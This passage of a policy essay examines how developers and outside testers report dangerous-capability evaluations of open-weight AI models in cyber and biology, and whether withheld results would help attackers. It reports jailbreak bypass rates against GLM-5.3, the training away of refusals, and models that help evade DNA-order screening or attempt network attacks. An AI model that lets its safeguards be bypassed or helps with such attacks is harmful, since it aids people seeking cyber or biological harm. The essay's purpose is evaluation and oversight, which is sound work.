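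SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November, and sent OpenAI its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Readers can judge from these dates how much time the testers had and whether OpenAI could still have acted on their findings.

OpenAI did act on one finding. SecureBio tests whether a model will help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for such help, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

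SecureBio also published results for a version without any biological safeguards, which would matter more for an open-weight model than such a repair. That version scored 69.8% on the screening test, slightly below the 72.8% that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored in the same condition. SecureBio was evidently willing to publish an overall score for a sensitive agent task, the kind of result that OpenAI left out for gpt-oss.

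The report also states that its knowledge-test scores exclude questions the model refused. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the full virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It did better than GPT-6 Astra on some knowledge tests and worse on others, and SecureBio concluded that there had been no distinct jump in biological capability.

SecureBio still lets developers read its reports before publication. Under its rules for all assessments, a developer can flag confidential business information for removal but may not remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio says whether any redactions affect its conclusions and discloses whether it received funding. At least formally, developers therefore have less power over the text than OpenAI had over METR's account of gpt-oss.

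SecureBio's earlier reports suggest that it applies these rules in practice. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio wrote that OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best models refused over 90%. A developer who could edit the report freely might have preferred to leave that comparison out.

Timing partly explains the contrast with gpt-oss, since SecureBio tested that model in 2025 and SecureBio's published reports on OpenAI's closed models date from 2026. It does not explain the contrast with Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and it reported those dates and that the biological filter was off. Thinking Machines used other testers, who may work under other rules, but it could have given the same basic facts about FAR.AI's access without revealing any test questions.

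## Government and independent tests of open-weight models

The reviewers of gpt-oss and the testers of Inkling depended on the developers for access. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can test it without permission and publish the results. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have done so with several Chinese models, as have non-profits, security firms and a rival AI company. Most of them looked at cyberattacks, and they have published much less about chemistry and biology.

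### What governments could test, and when

A government test is most useful while the developer can still hold back the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, only just in time. They don't mention having access before the launch, or to anything beyond the model that Moonshot's customers could use, and they ran only a selection of tests because of Kimi K3's "hosting setup". In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the same month, UK AISI said it planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way as other open models once the weights were public, which suggests that it did not have them yet.

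The government got access to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, no earlier than the public did. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded them from the public site Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. According to its summary of the report (CAISI, 2026), the agency finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after people could first copy the weights.

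OpenAI named outside reviewers of gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines named outside testers of Inkling. All of them were private, but governments could also have had access.

Governments sometimes get more than the public version of a closed model. For its capability tests, CAISI ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards off. These safeguards are filters outside the model that block dangerous requests or answers. Switching them off makes the comparison with GLM-5.2 fairer, because a blocked answer could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of ability. But it also means that outsiders can rerun the tests on GLM-5.2 but not on the closed models CAISI compared it with.

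### Kimi K3's cyber results

The joint assessment relied mainly on two tests. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw and earns credit for partial progress. The best outcome is a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

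The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agencies gave the model initial access to the network and let it make ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI published the results as charts and text. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading US models' average on ExploitBench, a figure the agencies' text omits.

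| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3's 32% score reflects partial progress on many tasks. It never reached a full exploit on any of the 41 flaws. If those flaws are a fair sample of similar ones, its true success rate could still be as high as about 9%, far below the US models' 49%.

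The network attack result is harder to interpret. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The other nine attempts must have averaged about 15 steps, since all ten averaged 17. TechInformed notes that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so step 17 isn't halfway through the work.

If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The failed attempts might alert someone on a real network, but the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built-in path to the target. Given these limits, the agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. They also found that its safeguards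 did not stop it from trying.

The agencies state the danger more directly than most developers do for their own models, and they support the statement with task counts, numbers of attempts and a limit on computation. But their text doesn't name the US models in the comparison. They also rated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which they acknowledge makes the rating less precise than the ratings of other models.

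The score for GLM-5.2 shows why the settings matter. Earlier in July, CAISI reported a score of 21.4% for that model on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment gives 24.4% without explaining the change, which might be due to a different limit on how long the model could work. The three-point difference is small compared with the gap between Kimi K3 and the US models, but it is more than a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

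The joint assessment of Kimi K3 contains no chemical or biological results. The agencies updated the page on 12 August, after the planned release date for the weights, and it still covered only cyber capabilities. They describe these as the focus of the evaluation and don't say whether they ran any other dangerous-capability tests.

### How far behind are open models?

UK AISI measures the gap between open and closed models in months. For each open model, it looks for an earlier closed model that performed about equally well, then counts the time between their releases.

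UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, which ranged from those a technically trained non-specialist could do to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The lag of four to seven months that UK AISI reports for open models in general comes from these two results.

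The range fits GLM-5.2 better than the other open model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks, V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. On the simulated network, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading cyber models even when new, so V4-Pro's lag there was more than seven months. UK AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, which may be why this result did not widen the range.

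UK AISI also reports that the gap is narrowing. Its earlier estimate was six to ten months, for open models released between January and September 2025. That estimate came from internal tests, and UK AISI doesn't explain why it published neither the scores nor the names of the models. OpenAI released gpt-oss during those months, so UK AISI may well have tested it, but the post doesn't mention it. UK AISI published charts and a description of its method for the newer estimate of four to seven months, but outsiders can't check the earlier one, so they can't confirm the trend.

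The tests probably understate what open models can do, as UK AISI acknowledges, because the institute made no special effort to improve their performance. Comparing average attempts also favors expensive models, because it ignores how many attempts a fixed budget buys. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Anthropic model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one run with Opus cost as much as about 70 with V4-Pro.

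CAISI takes a different approach and puts all models on one scale of ability. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates both quantities from many models' results on many tasks. On its published scale, a model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-rated model has a 50% chance, the higher-rated one should have about a 91% chance.

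The method lets CAISI compare models that have not all attempted the same tasks. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on a set of hacking puzzles from only some of the puzzles, and marked the figure as an estimate. The method relies on the strong assumption that cyber ability is a single trait, so a model that is good at one kind of cyber work will be correspondingly good at the rest. Kimi K3's rating depends heavily on this assumption because CAISI had results for only one kind of cyber work.

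### A government check on gpt-oss

In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released five weeks earlier. The results table covers seven models, including gpt-oss, and eight benchmarks, two of them on cybersecurity.

| CAISI's cyber scores (%) | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
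| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |

CAISI's cybersecurity scores fill a gap in OpenAI's evidence. Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models only in biology. In cybersecurity, they compared it with o3. In CAISI's table, gpt-oss scores higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 by about 6 points on one cybersecurity test and 14 on the other. So gpt-oss may have added more to the cybersecurity capabilities of open models than OpenAI's biology comparison suggests.

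CAISI doesn't state which of the two gpt-oss models it tested, gives no margins of error in the table, and leaves out Qwen 3 Thinking and the original Kimi K2, which OpenAI considered the strongest competing models in biology. The scores don't contradict OpenAI's judgment that gpt-oss was below its High threshold, since that judgment was about absolute ability.

CAISI published no chemical or biological misuse test of Kimi K2 Thinking. The rest of its report covers political censorship. The agency found, for example, that the model's answers agreed with Chinese government talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

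Japan has since begun publishing such tests too. Its AI Safety Institute released a short note and a detailed report on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on 30 October 2026, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

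CAISI comes closest to testing for biological misuse in its report on GLM-5.2. The agency asked the model a private set of sensitive biological questions and recorded whether it answered and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check the answers for accuracy, so a model that confidently made up answers could score as badly as one that gave expert advice. The result therefore measures the model's willingness to help but not how useful its help would be.

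CAISI published these results as charts. It gives the number of requests in its private cyber set (30) but not the number in its biological set, and it doesn't explain why either set is private. It calls the biological questions sensitive, which hints that it withheld them because they could be dangerous, but publishing the number of questions would hardly be dangerous.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that, in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). This seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious cyber requests.

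The difference probably comes from how the testers worded their requests. All of CAISI's 30 cyber requests stated a clearly harmful purpose. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose, the model never refused either. A tester who used only one of these sets would have concluded that the model had reasonable safeguards or none, depending on the set.

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it, a problem CAISI avoided through its special access. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in cyber and biology, but in cyber, at least, the comparison with Opus 4.7 can't be based on a complete set of results.

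Still, different testers broadly agree about GLM-5.2's cyber ability. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, puts it in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though less reliable. CAISI and UK AISI also found it comparable to Opus 4.6, on different tasks. In Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but never finished a challenge. Similarly, UK AISI found that it stalled at step 11 of the simulated network attack. No single test is decisive, but three groups using different tools are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

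### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It said it would therefore withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

Outside tests after the release support the warning and cast doubt on the safeguards. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests, the firm's best result so far for an openly available model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards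 in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They also note that CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September.

Fasano and colleagues report that the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so a reader might reasonably discount that comparison. The basic finding about GLM-5.3 is easier to trust because anyone with the weights can try to reproduce it.

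Someone who can retrain GLM-5.3 doesn't need to jailbreak it, so a high bypass rate is mainly evidence that people who can't retrain it can misuse it too.

### Measuring what refusals hide

Dombrowski and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI designed their toolkit to measure what they call the safety gap, the extra danger a model poses without its safeguards.

Ideally, a tester would ask realistic, dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could itself be a serious security risk. They measured two things separately instead. The first is knowledge, which they tested with almost 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The second is compliance, the share of 1,111 openly dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer. They then multiplied the two:

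effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The tests covered five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, so Meta's training seems to have taught the models to withhold knowledge without removing it.

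To see why the gap grows with size, suppose that removing the safeguards raises every model's compliance from 5% to 95%.

| Illustration | Accuracy | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Large model | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Both models look about equally safe with safeguards in place, although the large one contains much more knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models.

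The absolute numbers deserve more caution. A model that guessed on every four-option question and complied with 95% of requests would score 0.24 without any knowledge of biology. The measure also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions about as well as harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues admit that they have overestimated the danger if it doesn't. Neither half of the measure tests whether the answers would help a person do anything, which was the aim of Meta's uplift study.

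Removing the models' refusals sometimes reduced their general ability. After fine-tuning, they typically scored 10 to 30 points lower on simple trivia questions, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Another method of removing refusals caused almost no loss. An evaluator who tried only one method could therefore underestimate how capable an attacker's model would be.

Dombrowski and colleagues also withheld evidence, publishing the dangerous questions without the answers and stating that they did so to avoid information hazards. Anyone can still rerun the compliance test, since the toolkit only has to check whether a model complied.

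### Llama 3 in conversation

Meta's uplift study found that its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave no significant benefit in planning chemical or biological attacks. A RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), reached a much more worrying conclusion about the same model.

Brent and McKelvey held conversations with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which they chose as a test case for other viruses. They judged that all three models gave accurate instructions and guidance. They conclude that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

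Meta tested whether people with Llama 3 planned better than people with the internet alone, while Brent and McKelvey tested whether the model could give correct guidance at all. Brent and McKelvey's evidence is a set of conversations with no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift. Both studies could be right if the same guidance was available online, or if Meta's participants didn't know what to ask.

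Brent and McKelvey mainly dispute the idea that the need for tacit knowledge protects society from novices with good instructions. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that language models can put into words much of what makes such projects succeed. If they are right, developers rely too much on tests of tacit knowledge for reassurance.

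One determined person's success shows that it is possible, but not how often others would succeed, and making explosives is different from virology. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is more direct evidence, and it found no significant uplift even with newer models. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and its novices were not quite the motivated users Brent and McKelvey have in mind.

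Brent and McKelvey found that Llama 3.1 405B and the two closed models all gave accurate guidance, so an attacker in 2024 would not have needed open weights to get it. But because nobody can withdraw the Llama model, other researchers can ask it the same questions years later.

### Developers that publish no safety evaluation

All these tests examine the models themselves, so they can't show whether a developer ran its own safety tests. A developer that ran tests but withheld the results can look similar from outside to one that ran none.

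Meta and Thinking Machines disclosed that they ran dangerous-capability tests but withheld most of the results. Other developers have published no such tests.

| Developer and model | Safety evidence it published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | Method and conclusion of a chemical and biological trial | Every numerical result of that trial |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | Kinds of test and an overall conclusion | Scores for dangerous capabilities |
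| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | How often the released model complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy | Any dangerous-capability test |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None, as of mid-2025 | Any safety evaluation |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | No results for cyber capability, agent security or safeguards | Any test of those three |

The entries for Alibaba and DeepSeek come from Dombrowski and colleagues. The entry for Z.ai comes from CAISI, which checked the developer's published claims under each heading. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch. Meta described its method for testing Llama 3 in some detail, so Dombrowski and colleagues are too harsh on that model when they write that Meta reports neither methods nor results for its weapons tests of the Llama models.

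Nobody outside Z.ai knows whether it ran the test, so it may have had no result to withhold. Its silence is less misleading than an unsupported reassurance, because readers have no reassuring conclusion to rely on, but it is also less informative. Meta at least said what kind of trial it had run, which gave critics something specific to ask for.

Outsiders can make up for Z.ai's silence more easily than for the details missing from Meta's account of its Llama 3 trial. At least four groups tested GLM-5.2 after its release without needing anything from Z.ai, and together they established roughly how good it was at hacking and how readily it helped. Studying the Llama 3 weights would not reveal how many teams took part in Meta's trial or how far apart the two groups' scores were.

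### What public weights let outsiders check

Outsiders can check a developer's benchmark scores if the benchmark is public. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.2, partly to check that it had set up the model correctly. It also found that scores on several mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had written for them, so a tester who didn't know about the prompt would have underestimated the model. If a developer withholds its best prompts for dangerous-capability tests, outsiders may well get lower scores and wrongly conclude that the developer exaggerated the danger.

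Refusals are also easy to test, but the results depend on who hosts the model. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results from the downloaded weights, especially on safeguards. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service with a filter and from the released weights without one. But Agarwal turned on the model's step-by-step reasoning only in the first test, so the reasoning setting could also explain any difference in results. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, makes a cleaner comparison between models. It tests that family alongside Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 88 chat tasks and uses the same autograder for every answer.

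Outsiders can in principle also measure what a model does after someone has trained away its refusals, but they need a lot of hardware. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight H100 processors, and they had to write separate code for Llama 3.1 405B. Inkling is more than three times that size, and TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The newest models are therefore the hardest for a small research group to check.

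Even CAISI, which has the hardware, tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained refusals in place, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound. Leaving the refusals in place probably made little difference for exploit-building, because the model didn't refuse those tasks, but it would matter much more for biology.

Better hardware doesn't give outsiders access to private test questions, including those in OpenAI's biology tests, CAISI's 30 cyber requests, and CAISI's biological set. An outsider who distrusts the government's refusal figures can write new questions and see whether the pattern holds, but can't check whether the original questions were fair.

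Outsiders also can't recover a developer's unpublished thresholds, such as OpenAI's for gpt-oss, from the weights. The government reports don't provide alternative thresholds. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with other models four days before its weights were due, but they didn't name any result that would have led them to advise Moonshot against the release.

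## Would publishing the withheld results help an attacker?

Some of the evidence that developers withhold would be dangerous to publish. Other omitted details, such as the number of teams in Meta's Llama 3 trial, could hardly help an attacker. Results between these extremes, such as scores for each stage of an attack, are harder to judge.

### The case for withholding

The argument for withholding has three premises: some test results show where a model is useful for harm, attackers read published reports and would act on them, and nobody can undo publication. If all three hold, a developer that is unsure about a result should withhold it, because it can still publish later.

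The first premise is true of some results. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that someone could train a model on the questions from a dangerous-capability test, or reuse the techniques that testers developed to bring out dangerous abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives examples of hazardous information, including details on how to acquire a weapon or complete critical parts of an attack, and details about specific pathogens that are not widely known. A model's average score on 100 questions does not fall into any of these categories.

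The second premise is hard to test because attackers rarely disclose what they have read. A report could help a novice even when the weights are public, because a novice who questions the model directly may not know which of its answers are right. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, language models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that untrained people struggle to get or recognise a model's best work. A biologist's grades for the model's answers would remove much of that difficulty. This seems the best reason for withholding material about a model that anyone can download, and it applies to graded answers, rubrics and annotated plans.

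The third premise is true, but nobody can undo the release of the weights either, so secrecy also does permanent harm if the safety claim is wrong.

Public weights also affect how long details need to stay secret. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests that evaluators could share a model's specific vulnerabilities more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set time such as 12 months. With an open-weight model, attackers can use a published weakness for as long as anyone runs an unfixed copy. Evaluators therefore have reason to be more cautious about publishing exploitable details, but not about publishing facts that nobody could exploit.

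### What each item would give away

| Withheld item | What an attacker would gain | What a checker loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' attack plans | Ready-made plans, and the experts' view of which are sound | A way to judge whether the grading was fair |
| Test questions | Topics to pursue, if the questions concern real threats | Whether the test resembles any part of an attack |
| Rubrics | Expert answers to those questions | Whether good answers lost marks |
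| Data for adversarial fine-tuning | A shortcut to a more dangerous model | Whether the testers tried as hard as an attacker would |
| Fine-tuned weights | The more dangerous model itself | The chance to rerun the tests on it |
| Average scores | A rough idea of which model to choose | The main evidence for the verdict |
| Sample sizes | Nothing | How large an effect the trial could have missed |
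| Grader agreement | Nothing | How far grading errors could have moved the score |
| Thresholds | Very little | How close the model came to the line |

Developers have good reason to withhold the plans, the hazardous questions and their rubrics, the fine-tuned weights and the more specialised training data, because these could help an attacker. People checking the report lose a good deal of evidence as a result, but developers can reduce that loss. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

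A developer can also publish one question with the dangerous parts blacked out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found no sample questions in the reports on three closed models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that a single example would give outsiders valuable insight into a test while preserving many of the benefits of keeping it private. A mock example by McCaslin and colleagues hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows what the question requires, roughly how long each hidden passage is, and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test.

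Average scores seem worth publishing, although they are slightly more sensitive than they look. A marginal-risk claim requires a comparison with named rival models, and an attacker can use the same comparison to choose a model. For example, an attacker who read about Reflection's small trial of Beam would prefer Kimi K3, which had the higher average. But general benchmark tables already show roughly which open models are strongest, and without the comparison nobody can check the claim that a release adds little risk.

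It is much harder to see how publishing sample sizes and grader agreement would help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that calls its own approach precautionary, still includes the participants' backgrounds, the main findings, human baselines and any concerns about statistical power in its list of what evaluators should publish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) includes team size in its list of biosecurity information that developers could report.

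Other groups have published such numbers. The comparison table by Gupta and colleagues gives sample sizes for two of Anthropic's trials, one with 30 experts and one in a laboratory with eight people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) states that the study was too small for statistically significant results. Readers learn from that admission not to treat the result as reassurance, and it does not help an attacker.

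The Forum does support secrecy about the methods of uplift studies, which it would share in detail only with trusted experts or keep private. Meta did almost the reverse with Llama 3, publishing the method but not the numbers, though the Forum wrote its guidelines after that release.

Keeping thresholds secret from the public doesn't prevent developers from training their models to stay just below them, because developers already know the thresholds. Publishing a rule such as "the model must beat the median expert on both troubleshooting tests" would not be hazardous, though publishing a threshold that describes an attack in detail might be.

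### Stage scores and elicitation methods

Scores for each stage of an attack are the hardest case, because both sides have a strong argument.

If an attack has five independent stages, and a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 10% chance of completing the last, the novice's chance of completing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%. If a model raises the chance for the last stage to 50% and doesn't help with the others, the overall chance becomes about 33%, five times as high. The average over the five stages rises only from 74% to 82%, and a small trial could easily miss a change of that size.

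An attacker who saw the stage scores would learn that the model removes the main obstacle. If the model were weak at another stage, the attacker would also learn which stage required human help.

Reviewers need the same figures because the average hides the danger. People who guard against attacks in other ways, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA, also need them to see which stage has become easier. Their work matters more when nobody can repair the model.

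A developer could label the stages A to E, publish the score for each, and tell only a government body which is which. Readers would see whether one stage stood out. A specialist might guess which stage it was, but would probably have suspected it already. If this seemed too risky, the developer could publish only the largest gain at any stage. When Gupta and colleagues reported material uplift for radiological attacks, they could leave out the model's name, but a developer reporting on its own model can't do that.

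Whether to publish elicitation methods is also hard to decide. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes methods for bringing out more dangerous capabilities as potentially sensitive to share. But without them, a checker can't tell whether the testers came close to what an attacker could achieve. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many experts wanted developers to publish the methods, but there wasn't enough agreement to recommend it. It suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation or the general approach instead.

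For open-weight models, whether publication would help an attacker probably depends on which training method it reveals. People have already posted thousands of models with their safeguards removed, so keeping the methods for removing refusals secret gives little protection. Methods for making a model better at biology are rarer and more worth protecting. OpenAI's decision to describe its fine-tuning of gpt-oss only in outline is therefore easier to defend for the biology training than for the training that removed refusals.

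### Null results and positive results

Developers that release weights usually report reassuring results, which are the safest kind to publish. An attacker who reads a convincing null result learns that the model isn't worth the trouble, while a positive result shows that the effort might be worthwhile, and the details may show how to go about it. For instance, Zhang and colleagues catalogued 28 kinds of behaviour among people working with language models and examined which were associated with better outcomes. An attacker might find those findings more useful than the headline uplift figure.

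According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that there is less to hide because the evaluators have already checked for the ability, and that outsiders need the details to review the claim.

A developer that reports a negligible difference can't easily defend calling the figure too dangerous to print. Publishing a negligible difference would help nobody, so if publishing the figure would help an attacker, the difference probably mattered. An attack plan is dangerous even if the person who wrote it had no help from a model, and a small average can hide a large gain at one stage. Those may be reasons to withhold the plan or the results for that stage, but not the average.

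The Forum suggests that evaluators who find a model has crossed a capability threshold might publish little beyond the overall risk level. Once it is normal to publish only the harmless results in full, attackers and other readers can infer an alarming result from a missing one. A developer can avoid this by deciding which figures to publish before seeing them. If a result is bad enough, the developer can also keep the weights private, which would make a published score less useful to an attacker.

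### What to infer from silence

Most of the gaps in these reports are unexplained. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed what is now called the unravelling argument, which gives a reason to treat such silence as bad news.

In the AI version of this argument, developers have test scores spread evenly from 0 (harmless) to 100 (very dangerous). If nobody publishes, readers assume that each model scores 50, the average, so every developer with a score below 50 gains by publishing. Once they publish, the average among the silent developers is 75, so those between 50 and 75 publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish, and readers can safely assume the worst about any developer that stays silent.

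The argument assumes that readers know the developer has a score, that publishing is free, that nobody can lie and that readers care about the answer. It weakens quickly if some silence is innocent. Let q be the share of developers that would stay silent whatever their score, perhaps because a contractor owns the test or because they never ran one. The rest publish if their score is better than what readers assume about a silent developer. Readers' assumption has to match the true average of everyone who stays silent, and this gives

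assumed score = 100 / (1 + √q)

| Share silent for innocent reasons | Score that readers should assume |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 4% | 83 |
| 25% | 67 |
| 100% | 50 |

If a quarter of developers have innocent reasons for withholding results, a model whose results are withheld is likely to be more dangerous than average, but readers have no grounds for assuming it is as dangerous as it could be.

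A large share of the omissions in AI safety reports is probably innocent. Reed and colleagues found that seven items in the proposed reporting standard were missing entirely from all three reports. When nobody publishes something, its absence reveals little about any particular developer. People may also choose open-weight models mainly for their usefulness, in which case a developer gains little by publishing good safety scores.

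Still, a missing figure can be unfavourable. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, which made the model look considerably more capable. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the humans had faced a harder version of one of the six tests.

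Meta's silence about its chemical and biological trial is weak evidence of anything bad. The same paper left out the cyber trial's 22% figure, which Meta published elsewhere, so the company may have been keeping the paper short. Thinking Machines' silence about Inkling is a little more suspicious, because OpenAI had already shown that a developer could publish such scores. Neither company's silence shows that the hidden result was alarming, but readers have only the company's word for its conclusion in each case.

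### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists had a public dispute over withheld results long before AI developers did. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's research group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

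The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish the papers. The board, whose advice was not binding, voted unanimously against full publication, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. In its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the government asked the journals to print the general conclusions but omit details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

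The journals were willing to consider this only if flu researchers could still get the full details. By March 2012, the government had not managed to set up a secure way to share them. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that experts at a World Health Organization meeting had concluded that nobody could do it quickly. Export rules on sensitive information were one obstacle.

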